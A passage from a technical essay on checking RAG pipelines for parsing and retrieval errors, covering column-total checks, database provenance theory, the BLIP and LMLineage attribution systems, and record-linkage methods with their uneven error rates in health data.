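Suppose the invented page also had a row of totals, 6,050 for 2025 and 5,440 for 2024. If the parser reads 1,840 as 1,480, the first column adds up to 5,690 and the check fails by 360. *TableVision* (2026), a system for historical tables, includes a theory of what such a check can detect. Write each reading as the true value $v_i$ plus an error $e_i$, and the total as $t$ plus an error $e_t$. Since the true values add up to $t$, the check passes exactly when

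$$\sum_i e_i = e_t$$

Comparing a column's sum with its printed total catches any single wrong figure but misses errors that cancel out. If the parser swaps the figures for pumps and valves, one is 2,370 too low and the other 2,370 too high, so the column still adds up. The same is true whenever values move up or down within a column. *TableVision* reports that misplacing values in this way was the most frequent error of one of its transcribers. Printed subtotals help, because a value that moves from one group to another makes both groups' sums wrong.

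A total can also settle a disagreement between two parsers. Suppose the first reads the 2025 figures for pumps and valves as 4,210 and 1,340, and the second reads them as 4,270 and 1,840. The first parser's figures add up to 500 less than the total of 6,050. Using the second parser's figure for pumps would add 60, and using its figure for valves would add 500. Only the change to valves closes the gap, so the correct figures are 4,210 and 1,840, and each parser misread one of them. The method assumes that the total is correct and that at least one parser read each figure correctly. It fails if more than one combination of changes closes the gap, as when the parsers differ by 500 on both figures.

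Column totals still add up when the year headers are swapped, so detecting the swap requires an equation that links the two years. If the page also stated that valve revenue grew by 24%, the damaged table would fail that check. Similarly, if two months in a bank statement were swapped, an opening balance wouldn't match the previous closing balance.

A check can fail even when the parser made no error, because the document may contain a mistake, round its figures or follow an unusual convention. In *Reclassified to Conform* (2026), which rebuilds companies' financial statements as standard tables, 99.7% of the checks on 96 statements passed. All 15 failures were in statements from General Electric and Berkshire Hathaway, whose columns cover more than one entity, so the parts of a total could be in a different column from the total. On a random sample of 597 statements, 99.9% passed.

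Those rates cover only the checks the software could run. In both samples, more than a quarter of the checks could not be run, mostly because no filing stated how that year's figures should add up. A column of product prices or interest rates has no total to check against.

The check also loses its value if an earlier step has already used the same equation to adjust the figures. If a column is 500 short of its stated total, a model might change a figure to make up the difference. The column would then add up whether or not the new figure matched the page.

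### Errors that get past each check

The table compares the three kinds of check on the invented page, with the row of totals included. The rebuilding column uses Jha's formulas and threshold.

| Damage | Rebuild and compare | Second parser | Column totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,840 read as 1,480 | Missed | Caught, unless both misread it the same way | Caught |
| Year headers swapped | Missed | Caught, unless both swap them | Missed |
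| 2025 figures for pumps and valves exchanged | Missed | Caught, unless both exchange them | Missed |
| Valves row dropped | Probably caught | Caught, unless both drop it | Caught |
| Every 8 stored in the file as a 3 | Missed | Caught only if one parser reads the image | Caught |
| Title with the unit missing | Missed if the stored image excludes the title | Caught only if the other parser keeps the title | Missed |

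The rebuilding check would catch more damage with a lower tolerance. An operator could, for example, require every number in the extracted table to match the OCR reading exactly, cell by cell. That would flag the first three kinds of damage, but it would also flag a correct table whenever the OCR program misread a digit. On poor scans, this could send most tables to a person for review.

The missing unit is the hardest of these errors to catch. The rebuilding check compares only the region that the layout detector drew. If the detector leaves out the title, the stored image lacks it too, and the rebuilt table matches the image perfectly. A second parser helps only if it uses its own layout detector and the comparison covers the text around the table as well as the cells. It may work better to simply flag any table of amounts that has no currency or scale in its title, headers or cells.

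## What data provenance can and cannot trace

When a check fails or a user doubts an answer, someone has to find where on the page the figure came from. Provenance is information about where a piece of data came from and how it was produced. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) observed in *Data Provenance* that people typically lose this information when they copy, transcribe or transform databases. Database researchers have defined several kinds of provenance exactly, so it is possible to work out what a trace of a RAG answer can establish.

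### Lineage in a data warehouse

A data warehouse combines data from several sources into tables for analysis. If a figure in one of these tables looks wrong, an analyst needs the source rows it was derived from. In *Tracing the lineage of view data in a warehousing environment*, Cui, Widom and Wiener (2000) called those rows the figure's lineage and developed procedures for finding them.

Suppose that software has loaded the invented page into a database. One table holds the figures.

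| Row | Segment | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Pumps | 2025 | 4,210 |
| f2 | Pumps | 2024 | 3,960 |
| f3 | Valves | 2025 | 1,840 |
| f4 | Valves | 2024 | 1,480 |

Another holds the unit, which the report gives in the table's title and again in a note on accounting methods.

| Row | Place | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | Table title | thousands of euros |
| u2 | Accounting note | thousands of euros |

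This query looks up what valves earned in 2025:

```
SELECT DISTINCT figures.amount, units.unit
FROM figures, units
WHERE figures.segment = 'Valves' AND figures.year = 2025
```

It returns one row, "1,840, thousands of euros".

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, restate the definition of lineage for a single operation, Op, that produces a row $t$ from tables $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The lineage of $t$ is the largest choice of subsets $R'_1 \subseteq R_1, \dots, R'_n \subseteq R_n$ that meets two conditions:

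$$\text{Op}(R'_1, \dots, R'_n) = \{t\}$$

$$\text{Op}(R'_1, \dots, \{r\}, \dots, R'_n) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every row } r \text{ in every } R'_i$$

The first condition requires the chosen rows to produce $t$ and nothing else. The second excludes rows that contribute nothing, such as the two for pumps. Choosing the largest subsets ensures that every contributing row is included. For a query with several operations, the procedure works backwards through them one at a time. In the example, the lineage of the result is f3, u1 and u2.

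### Why, where and how

That lineage doesn't show that either of the two unit rows alone would have been enough. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced two ideas that are more precise.

Why-provenance lists the sets of input rows that are each sufficient to produce the result. Cheney and colleagues call such a set a witness. The example has two witnesses, {f3, u1} and {f3, u2}. If the database lost the title, the second witness would still produce the answer.

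Where-provenance identifies the cells that a single value came from. The query copied 1,840 from the amount cell of f3, while "thousands of euros" could have come from the unit cell of u1 or u2. As Cheney and colleagues point out, the source cell must contain the same value as the output. A calculated value therefore has no where-provenance. If a query adds the two 2025 figures to get 6,050, the lineage of the total is f1 and f3, but no cell contains 6,050.

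Where-provenance also depends on how the query is written. If two tables both contain a company's name, one query can copy it from the first table and another from the second, even though both queries always return the same results.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added how-provenance, which records how the inputs combined. It represents each input row by a variable. Multiplication means that the query used rows together, and addition means that they were alternatives. The how-provenance of the example is

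$$f_3 u_1 + f_3 u_2 = f_3\,(u_1 + u_2)$$

The multiplication here means only that the query needed both a figure and a unit, not that 1,840 is multiplied by a thousand.

An analyst can put values into this expression instead of running the query again. Setting $u_1$ to 0, to represent a lost title, leaves $f_3 u_2$, so the query would still return the answer. Setting both unit variables to 0 makes the expression 0, so the query would return nothing. The expression also gives the number of copies of the answer the query would return if it didn't remove duplicates. If an overlap between chunks had put row f3 into the table twice, setting $f_3$ to 2 and the unit variables to 1 would give 4 copies.

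Green and colleagues proved that this substitution works for any commutative semiring, a set of values that can be added and multiplied by the usual rules but not necessarily subtracted. The result covers queries that select, combine and merge rows, but not ones that depend on a row being absent.

In an example from their paper, two output rows have the same lineage, input rows $r$ and $s$, but different how-provenance:

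$$2r^2 + rs \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2s^2 + rs$$

If $s$ turns out to be unreliable and someone removes it, the first row survives because the query can also produce it from $r$ alone. The second disappears. The squares show that the query used the same input row twice, which a list of witnesses doesn't record. (Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" for the plain set of contributing rows that other papers call lineage.)

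These ideas are in practical use. Documentation on PGXN, a directory of PostgreSQL database extensions, describes functions that return a result's why- and how-provenance.

### The W3C's model of a process

Database provenance follows rows through queries, but a RAG pipeline also has files, programs and people. The W3C published a more general model, PROV, in 2013. It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing, such as a PDF, a table or an answer.
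- An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. A parsing run is an example.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

The model also defines relations between them. A simplified record for the invented page could include these lines:

```
parse-17     used                  annual-report.pdf
table-4      was generated by      parse-17
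table-4      was derived from      annual-report.pdf
parse-17     was associated with   parser 2.3
parser 2.3   acted on behalf of    the operator
```

Further lines would link the table to a chunk and the chunk to an answer. An overseer who doubts the answer could follow the links back to the file and see which parser version read it. If that version turned out to be faulty, the overseer could follow the links forward to every other answer that depended on it.

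PROV leaves the level of detail to whoever designs the record. An entity can be a whole report or one cell of a table. A record that links an answer only to "annual-report.pdf" is valid, but the reader has to search the entire report. The standard also has consistency rules, such as that an activity can't use an entity before that entity exists, but a record can follow all of them even if the parser misread every number.

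### Applying these ideas to a cited answer

Where-provenance would identify the region of the page that the parser copied the figure 1,840 from. The answer "1.84 million euros" has no where-provenance in the strict sense, because the model calculated it from that figure and the unit.

Why-provenance would identify the sets of chunks that are sufficient for the answer. If one chunk contains the whole table and its title, that chunk is enough. If chunking has separated the rows from the title, the answer requires the chunk with the rows and either the chunk with the title or the one with the accounting note, since both give the unit. How-provenance would record that the answer required both the figure and a unit, and that either of two chunks could supply the unit.

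The database definitions rely on knowing exactly what each operation does. *Supporting fine-grained database lineage tracking* describes tracing data lineage through a "black box function" as inherently difficult, and for this purpose a neural model is such a function. Any word in its input can influence any word in its output, so only the whole input is certain to include everything relevant, which doesn't help a reader who has ten long chunks to check.

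Missing inputs are a second problem. If the unit is missing, the database query returns nothing, which an operator can notice. A language model may still answer that valves earned 1,840 euros. It may also use something it learned in training. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026) explains that a model stores such knowledge in its parameters, which don't link back to the training data by default.

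Extra inputs can also change a model's answer. Adding rows to a database never removes a result from the kind of query that Green and colleagues studied. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested whether the same is true of three language models. They took a few sentences that were enough to produce an answer and added other sentences from the same document. The answer changed in an average of 6% to 12% of cases, depending on the model. A set of chunks that is enough to produce an answer alone may therefore not produce it when the model also receives other chunks.

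Software can test whether a copied value equals the one in a database cell, but a region of a scanned page contains only marks, which a person or program must read before there is a value to compare. If the parser returns 1,480 for a region that a person would read as 1,840, the number still came from that region, but the equality that defines where-provenance no longer holds.

This problem is smaller when the parser copies characters stored in a PDF, because the file records a code and a position for each character. A vision-language model that generates both the text and its coordinates makes the problem larger, because it can get the coordinates wrong too.

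### Recording provenance or inferring it later

Cheney and colleagues distinguish two ways to obtain provenance. An eager system records it as each step runs, which takes time and storage, but the record can remain useful after the source is gone. A lazy system works it out only when asked, using the source, the output and the operation. This adds no overhead beforehand, but it requires the source. Once a service deletes the uploaded file, as Google's File Search does after 48 hours, the lazy method no longer works for the parsing step unless someone else kept a copy.

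In *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines*, Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao (2025) combine two ways of tracing rows through programs that clean and merge tables. When a step removes rows but keeps the original row numbers, their software compares the numbers before and after. When a step joins two tables and the row numbers change, the software labels the input rows in advance. The researchers also tried to reconstruct joins afterwards by matching rows, but found this too demanding for large tables.

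In databases, both methods can give exact results because each operation has a defined meaning. In a RAG system, the choice between them affects how reliable the trace is.

Suppose a table gives the figure for valves as 1,480 in 2024 and 1,840 in 2025, and the parser misreads the 2025 figure as 1,480. If the parser recorded the cell's position, the trace leads to the 2025 column, where the reader sees 1,840 and finds the mistake. If the system instead infers the origin later by searching the page for 1,480, the trace leads to the 2024 column, where the number matches and only the year is wrong.

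The system can record most of the other steps just as directly. A chunker can store where each chunk begins and ends in the parsed text, and the retriever can store which chunks it returned. When the language model answers, the system can record which chunks the model received, but not which of them determined the answer. That part of the provenance has to be inferred, and two systems from 2026 do this in very different ways.

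### Finding text that is enough for the answer

Lin and colleagues developed the BLIP system partly for journalists extracting information from police records. The project covers more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages, and the journalists often checked a model's answers by reading whole documents.

BLIP looks for a small part of the text that leads the same model to the same answer. If $L(T, Q)$ is the model's answer to question $Q$ from the full text $T$, then a selection of sentences $P$ is a verifiable provenance when

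$$L(P, Q) \text{ is equivalent to } L(T, Q)$$

The selection is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. A minimal selection resembles a witness in a database, but BLIP finds it by running the model repeatedly, while a database can derive a witness from the query.

The search has two phases. BLIP first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their similarity to the question and answer. It gives the model the best block, then the best two, and so on until the original answer reappears. If that takes too many blocks, it switches to a binary search over the number of blocks. In the second phase, it removes sentences one at a time or in growing batches, restoring any whose removal changes the answer, until it can remove nothing more.

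Lin and colleagues tested the method on five sets of 500 questions about scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, contracts and medical texts, mainly with GPT-4o mini. With the recommended settings, the selected text averaged 2.8% to 11.3% of the document and took 4 to 10 seconds to find. Finding it cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question, so the total cost slightly more than doubled. On one set, removing sentences one at a time from the full text cost over 100 times as much as the original answer and took more than two hours.

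The selected text reproduced the answer in every case because BLIP keeps only selections that do. When two answers are worded differently, a language model judges whether they mean the same thing. Such judges were right about 94% of the time in a separate test. For numbers, users can require an exact match instead.

A simpler method is to ask the model which sentences supported an answer. The sentences GPT-4o named were enough to reproduce the answer only 74% of the time on average, and those GPT-4o mini named were enough 65% of the time. A model's own account of its sources is therefore much weaker evidence than a test of whether those sources are enough.

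A sufficient selection can still be a poor explanation. If a model calculates the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone gives the same result, so BLIP may return only that. If the question is what year a scientific paper came out, an entry in its reference list with the same year can reproduce the answer without supporting it. BLIP can search for alternative selections, but Lin and colleagues conclude that only a person can tell which ones support the answer.

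Eight people who used BLIP's selections to check answers rated the selections 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness on average, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search. The ratings don't measure how many wrong answers the selections helped people catch.

BLIP examines only the text given to the model, not the page that text came from. For the invented page with swapped year headers, it would probably return the damaged headers and the valves row, which reproduce the answer of 1.48 million euros. Lin and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, under which the selected text must lead a person to the same answer as the model. The damaged table meets that standard too, because anyone who reads it will conclude that valves earned 1.48 million euros in 2025.

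BLIP could help a reader notice a missing unit. If the answer is "1,840 euros" but the selected text contains no unit, a careful reader may wonder where "euros" came from.

### Matching an answer to similar text

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs beside an AI agent and traces each sentence the agent writes to a source, such as the user's instructions, a web page, a tool result or a stored memory. The system finds the passage in each source that is closest in meaning to the sentence, then chooses the source with the best match. It does this without rerunning the agent's model.

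It also gives the match a confidence. If the source sentence has confidence $c$ and its similarity to the output is $s$, the new sentence inherits

$$c' = c \times s$$

and the system attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In one recorded session, it attributed a sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

Unlike BLIP, LMLineage doesn't test whether the matched passage could produce the output. The main evaluation used ten Chinese questions, each with web pages and an answer, and had three models generate new answers. The system identified the right type of source (the user, the web or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences, and for 55% to 63% when the researchers joined the cases into longer sessions. A reader checking a number in an answer would need the right passage within a source, and the researchers haven't yet measured how often the system finds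 it.

The confidence is also a poor guide to whether the system chose the right source. Its expected calibration error was about 0.45 to 0.47 for the two models reported. The test set is small, with 63 to 70 sentences per model, and a language model helped label it.

Tracing took about one second per turn when the researchers replayed the longer sessions on a graphics processor, but 12 to 15 seconds on the original cases. On an ordinary processor, the median was 8.7 seconds, and a job with 70 sentences and 41 documents took 168 seconds. Tracing runs separately, so it doesn't delay the agent.

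Hou and colleagues chose to compare texts by meaning because models paraphrase their sources. When they replaced 75% of the words in a text at random, its similarity to the original fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. That tolerance helps in finding a paraphrased source, but it suggests that changing 1,840 to 1,480 would barely affect the score. The system might match an answer to a passage with a different figure and still report high confidence.

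Like BLIP, LMLineage traces provenance only as far back as the text it receives. Every input sentence starts with a confidence of 1, so a table that a parser has garbled is treated the same as one copied perfectly. Each sentence also has a label giving its origin, such as a file name or web address. A developer could presumably add the page region to this label and lower the starting confidence for text from a poor scan, but the parser would have to supply both the region and the confidence.

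### A correct trace to a wrong number

Suppose an operator has recorded every step and traces an answer to a chunk, then to a table cell, then to a box around the 2025 figure for valves on the original page. Every link is correct, but the answer is wrong because the parser read 1,840 as 1,480.

A perfect trace shows where a value came from, but not whether each step copied it correctly. Database researchers have long treated origin and accuracy as separate matters. Widom's *Trio* proposed a database that manages the accuracy of data as well as its lineage, so that a value can have a known origin and still be uncertain.

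The two are easy to confuse because they coincide for simple database operations. A record that a query copied a cell also establishes that the values are equal. They also coincide for some steps in a RAG pipeline. A chunker that only cuts text should leave every character unchanged, and a program can confirm this by comparing the chunk with the parsed text it came from.

Software cannot compare parsed text directly with a scanned page, because it has to read the page image first and can repeat the parser's mistake. The trace points the overseer to the part of the image to reread. This may save a lot of searching, especially in a long report, but the error is found only if someone or something rereads that part.

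Tracing is even worse at catching omissions, because provenance starts from a value in the output and leads back to its inputs. Cheney and colleagues leave the lineage of a row undefined if the row isn't in the output. If the parser drops the valves row, there is no extracted cell to trace. The system may then report total revenue of 4.21 million euros, with a correct trace to the figure for pumps. That trace doesn't show that a row is missing, although a reader who follows it to the page and looks at the whole table will see the valves row.

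## What record linkage teaches about wrong matches

A chunk can reproduce its page perfectly and still be the wrong chunk for the question. If someone asks what valves earned in 2025 and the retriever returns a passage from the 2024 report, the digits and the trace are both correct, but the answer is for the wrong year.

Statisticians have studied a similar problem, called record linkage, for decades. It means deciding whether two records refer to the same person, company or thing when they share no reliable identifier. For example, a researcher might join a hospital admission to a death registration by name, date of birth and postcode. If the match is wrong, each record can still look clean on its own, so nothing in the joined record shows that it describes two people.

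The linkage studies below are mostly about patients, and none is about RAG. Applying them to documents is an analogy, but a helpful one, because a retriever also matches two things, a question and a chunk, using details that may be wrong or missing.

### Scoring a possible match

The standard model dates from 1969, when Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, described how to compare two records field by field. Each field has two probabilities:

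- $m$ is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to the same person or thing. It is below 1 because of typing errors, changes of address and so on.
- $u$ is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when they belong to different ones.

Agreement on a field adds one weight to the pair's score, and disagreement adds another, which is normally negative:

$$w_{\text{agree}} = \log_2\frac{m}{u} \qquad w_{\text{disagree}} = \log_2\frac{1-m}{1-u}$$

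The model works with any base of logarithm, but 2 is common. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to English hospital records. It sets $m$ at 0.9 and $u$ at 0.00001 for the patient's National Health Service (NHS) number, so agreement adds about 16.5. For sex, $m$ is also 0.9 but $u$ is 0.5, so agreement adds only 0.8. Similarly, agreement on a rare surname counts for more than agreement on a common one.

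Two thresholds then divide the pairs by score. Pairs above the upper one become links, pairs below the lower one become non-links, and a person decides the pairs in between, a step called clerical review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given rates of false and missed links, no other rule using the same comparisons leaves fewer pairs undecided. They wanted to minimize undecided pairs because manual decisions are expensive.

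Adding up the weights assumes that errors in one field are independent of errors in another. Fellegi and Sunter believed that the method would still work if errors were somewhat dependent, provided the files held enough identifying information. The assumption is doubtful for chunks, because a cut that removes a heading can remove both the company and the year.

A missing field gets a weight of zero, so it counts neither for nor against a match. Many systems still work this way. For example, *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) left missing fields out of the score instead of treating them as disagreements.

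### A chunk that has lost its year

In an invented example, a system matches questions to chunks by company and year. Company has an $m$ of 0.95 and a $u$ of 0.01, and year has an $m$ of 0.98 and a $u$ of 0.20. These are the possible scores for a question about one company in 2025:

| Company | Year | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 6.57 + 2.29 | 8.9 |
| Agrees | Missing | 6.57 + 0 | 6.6 |
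| Agrees | Disagrees | 6.57 − 5.32 | 1.2 |
| Missing | Missing | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Disagrees | Agrees | −4.31 + 2.29 | −2.0 |

With a threshold of 6, the system correctly rejects a chunk from the same company's 2024 report, which scores 1.2. But if chunking has cut off the year, the same chunk scores 6.6 and passes, because the evidence against it is gone. A chunk that has lost both labels scores 0 and fails, so in this example losing only the year is more dangerous than losing both labels.

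A score of 6.6 means that agreement on the company is 95 times as likely for the right chunk as for a wrong one. That may not be enough to identify the right chunk, because there are many more wrong ones. If the collection has one chunk for each of 100 companies in each of five years, the company's name fits five chunks. Without the years, the chance of picking the right one is only one in five.

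Counting a missing year as a disagreement would keep the wrong chunks out, but it would also reject the right chunk whenever that chunk had lost its year. Raising the upper threshold to 7 and setting a lower one at 6 would instead send chunks without a year to a person.

Missing fields do less harm when the remaining ones are almost unique. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues chose their threshold after reviewing the combinations of fields by hand. They accepted 1,809 extra links with neither an NHS number nor a postcode because the sex, date of birth and hospital's own patient number agreed. A company name alone leaves many more possible matches.

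### How false matches bias results

A single false match gives one wrong answer, but record linkage researchers are more concerned with how false matches affect analyses of thousands of joined records. This also matters for anyone who uses a RAG system to fill a database.

Suppose an analyst has the advertising budgets of 1,000 companies and uses a RAG system to look up their revenues. The analyst then fits a straight line to find how much revenue rises with each extra euro of advertising. The slope of the line is

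$$\hat\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(X, Y)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

where $X$ is advertising and $Y$ is revenue. If a share $\lambda$ of the revenues come from the wrong companies, the slope becomes a mixture. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, give it as

$$\hat\beta = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\beta_{\text{true}} + \lambda\,\hat\beta_{\text{false}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the slopes among the true and the false matches. This assumes that advertising has the same mean and variance in both groups. If the false matches are random, a company's advertising is unrelated to the revenue of the stranger matched with it, so $\hat\beta_{\text{false}}$ is about zero and the slope shrinks to $(1-\lambda)$ of its true value. With a true slope of 2 and a fifth of the revenues mismatched, the analyst would find a slope of about 1.6.

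Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan recognised in 1965 that matching errors could distort later analyses. *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses* describes an experiment with real data from rural Tanzania that compared automatic linkage with a more reliable linked dataset. It reports that false matches, which reached 40% at the loosest threshold, weakened the association under study.

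An analyst who knows the share of false matches, $\lambda$, can restore the slope by dividing it by $(1-\lambda)$. Scheuren and Winkler describe this correction in *Regression Analysis of Data Files That Are Computer Matched* (1993), but they doubt the 1965 work's assumption that a record is equally likely to be mismatched with any other. A typing error in a name usually leads to a similar name, not a random one. Their method adjusts the slope using the two best candidates for each record and the probability that each is correct. *Regression Analysis with Linked Data* derives an unbiased estimate of the slope when the link probabilities are known.

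False matches in a document collection would often be far from random. A retriever that gets the year wrong may still find the right company, whose revenue probably hasn't changed much. If the true slope is 2 and the slope among the 20% of matches that are false is 1.8, the overall slope is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.96, which is almost right. Dividing it by 0.8 would make the estimate worse, raising it to 2.45. The analyst therefore needs to know both how many matches are false and what kind they are.

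More recent corrections try to deal with this. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) considers mismatches that depend on the variables in the analysis. In its simulated example, about 30% of 1,000 records are mismatched, and records with high outcomes are mismatched more often.

A stricter threshold removes false matches, but it also loses true ones. Robach and colleagues compared linkage programs on simulated files of 250 and 300 records, with 200 people in both. Only 2% of the values in each identifying field were wrong, though one of the four fields could also change over time. The program with the lowest share of false links (8% of its links) found only 17% of the true ones. The program that found the most true links (61%) also had the highest share of false ones (51%).

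### Missed matches fall unevenly

In health data, true matches are often not lost at random, so losing them does more harm than just shrinking the analyst's sample.

*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) tested the rules that England's health service used to link hospital visits by the same patient. The rules were applied to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care that also had a separate, carefully checked patient number. They made false matches in 0.2% of cases but missed 4.1% of true matches, which lowered the apparent readmission rate by 3.8%. After adjustment for age and other factors, the odds of at least one missed match were 3.59 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 1.35 times as high for Asian patients.

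The 2017 study looked at general hospital records of children and young people. The existing rules required exact agreement on most of the fields they used. The researchers added a second step based on the weights described above. The table shows the percentage of records with a missed match:

| Patients | Existing rules, 1998–2003 | Existing rules, 2010–2015 | With weights, 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
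| All | 8.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| White | 6.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Asian | 7.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chinese or other ethnic group | 11.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Address outside England | 69.4 | 31.6 | 0.8 |

By 2010, the rules still missed nearly a third of the matches for patients from outside England, even though the overall rate of missed matches looked negligible. The errors also affected results unevenly. Over the whole period, the estimated share of patients readmitted within a year was 18.4% under the existing rules, close to the reference figure of 18.7%. But for patients with no fixed address, the estimated odds of readmission were 0.40 times those of patients in less deprived areas, compared with a reference figure of 0.58.

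These comparisons depend on the reference set of correct matches. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues had no outside set for the general records, so they built their own using a similar scoring method, extra fields and manual review. The table would omit any match that both methods missed.

Similar gaps appear in national data. *Ethnic differences in COVID-19 mortality in the second and third waves* used census records for England, 94.6% of which had been linked to patient registers. The odds of a failed link were 5.81 times as high for people in the "other" ethnic group as for White British people.

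Uneven linkage doesn't always distort findings, and minorities aren't always overrepresented among the unlinked records. In *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health*, only 50.4% of 220,864 mental health records linked to the census, and linkage rates were lowest among young adults, ethnic minorities and people in deprived areas. Weighting the data to compensate barely changed the mortality estimates. *Linkage of maternity hospital episode statistics birth records to birth registration* found that the unlinked records were more often those of white babies, although most of the differences were small.

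A missed match does the most harm when people treat the missing link as evidence that an event didn't happen. *GUILD* (Gilbert, Lafferty and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of babies who die within a day or two of birth, sometimes before they have a name or NHS number. Their records are harder to link, so a study that relies on links to find deaths will underestimate infant mortality. Similarly, a hospital that records patients' details badly will seem to have few readmissions and so to perform well.

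By analogy, a company whose accident reports parse badly could appear to have a good safety record. An overall error rate might not reveal this. If 100 of an operator's 10,000 documents fail, the overall rate is 1%, but if 80 of those failures are among the 200 documents from one supplier, that supplier's rate is 40%. Operators can look for such clusters by calculating error rates for each source, language and file type.

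### How the field checks its matches

The most direct safeguard is to have people review a sample of pairs. Barboi and colleagues did this with 62,000 pairs of records from four databases in Indiana. Two people judged each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had the full records in front of them and still disagreed on 3.9% of the pairs. Scheuren and Winkler warn that manual review is slow, costly and prone to error.

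For a RAG system, the reviewer would compare the question with the original page, since the chunk might have lost the detail that shows it is a wrong match. The sample should include rejected chunks as well as accepted ones, because any missed matches would be among the rejected chunks.

Researchers also compare the linked records with the unlinked ones. If they differ in age, region or income, the linked sample may not represent everyone. Similarly, an operator could compare the share of scans among cited documents with their share of the whole collection. A much lower share among cited documents would be a reason to check whether the system is missing scans, though people might just ask about them less often.

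Sensitivity analysis repeats a study with different matching thresholds. In the hospital records from 1998 to 2003, false matches fell from 3.7% at the loosest threshold to 2.5% at the strictest, but missed matches rose from 2.3% to 6.8%. If a finding changes much between these two thresholds, it depends on doubtful matches.

Robach and colleagues also describe a test in which the researcher adds made-up people to one file and counts how many the software links to the other. These links must be false, because the made-up people have no match there. If 100 made-up records added to a file of 300 real ones produce five links, the real ones probably produce about 15 false links, which would be 10% of 150 total links.

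The test can badly underestimate false links. For one program in the simulation, it estimated that 8% of links were false when 51% were. An operator could adapt the idea by adding chunks about invented companies to a test index, which would show whether the system confuses companies. To check whether it also confuses years, the operator would need invented chunks about the right company in the wrong year.

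All of this requires information that analysts often lack. To protect privacy, one organisation may link the records while another analyses them, so the linkers never see the outcomes and the analysts never see the names. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the GUILD guidance to get the necessary information across this divide. It covers four steps:

- Data providers describe whom the data covers, and how they collected and cleaned the identifying details.
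- Linkers describe their method, give error rates, compare linked with unlinked records and supply a match score for each record.
- Analysts explain how they allowed for linkage errors and test how much their assumptions matter.
- Authors include this information in their reports where possible.

GUILD isn't a checklist or a minimum standard. *Good Practice Data Linkage (GPD)*, a later German guideline, builds on GUILD and adds administrative and legal matters.

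A RAG pipeline can have a similar divide. The parser may have found no heading on a page, but if it passes on only the text, that information never reaches the retriever or the person who reads the answer.

### Errors that two checks both miss

If two checks examine the same tables, some errors will get past both. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch and mark some, release them and later catch a second batch. If the second batch includes half of the marked fish, it probably includes about half of all the fish. Statisticians apply the same reasoning to linked lists of people, for example to estimate how many a census missed.

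In an invented case, check A finds 60 errors in a set of tables and check B finds 50, including 30 that A also found. People have confirmed all of them against the original pages. Check B caught 30 of A's 60 errors, so if the checks are independent, B catches about half of all errors. Its 50 would then imply a total of 100:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

Together the checks found 80 different errors (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain.

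Now suppose there are another 40 errors that neither check can find. For example, if check A adds up columns and check B compares two parsers, the 40 could be tables in which both parsers swapped the year headers. The columns still add up, and the parsers' outputs match. The three counts don't change, so the estimate is still 100. But the true total is 140, and 60 errors remain instead of 20.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever errors that are hard for one check are also hard for the other. If each error has its own chances $p_A$ and $p_B$ of being caught, the estimate is approximately

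$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\overline{p_A}\;\overline{p_B}}{\overline{p_A\,p_B}}$$

where a bar means the average over all errors. When the two chances rise and fall together, the bottom of the fraction is larger than the top, so the estimate is too low. When each check is good at finding what the other misses, the estimate is too high.

The method also depends on record linkage, because someone has to decide which errors on the two lists are the same. If five of the 30 shared errors have different descriptions on the two lists and nobody notices that they match, the overlap appears to be 25 and the estimate rises to 120.

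Similar reasoning can estimate how many errors go unnoticed because two parsers agree. Suppose two parsers read 10,000 figures and disagree on 100. A person checks the pages and finds that the first parser was wrong 60 times and the second 40 times. If their errors were independent, the number of figures that both got wrong would be about 60 × 40 / 9,900, or 0.24. But parsers that read the same smudge or faulty character map don't make independent errors, so the real number could be much higher.

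To catch errors missed because of shared blind spots, people can compare the original pages with a random sample of the figures that passed. If they check 300 of the 9,900 figures and find no errors, the operator can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, which still allows for nearly 100 errors.

### Where the analogy fails

The linkage model separates identifying details from the information of interest and scores only the identifying details. If a parser misreads 1,840 as 1,480 in a chunk with the right company and year, the match is still correct and the score is 8.9. Linkage methods can help find a chunk about the wrong thing, but they can't detect an incorrect number in a correctly matched chunk.

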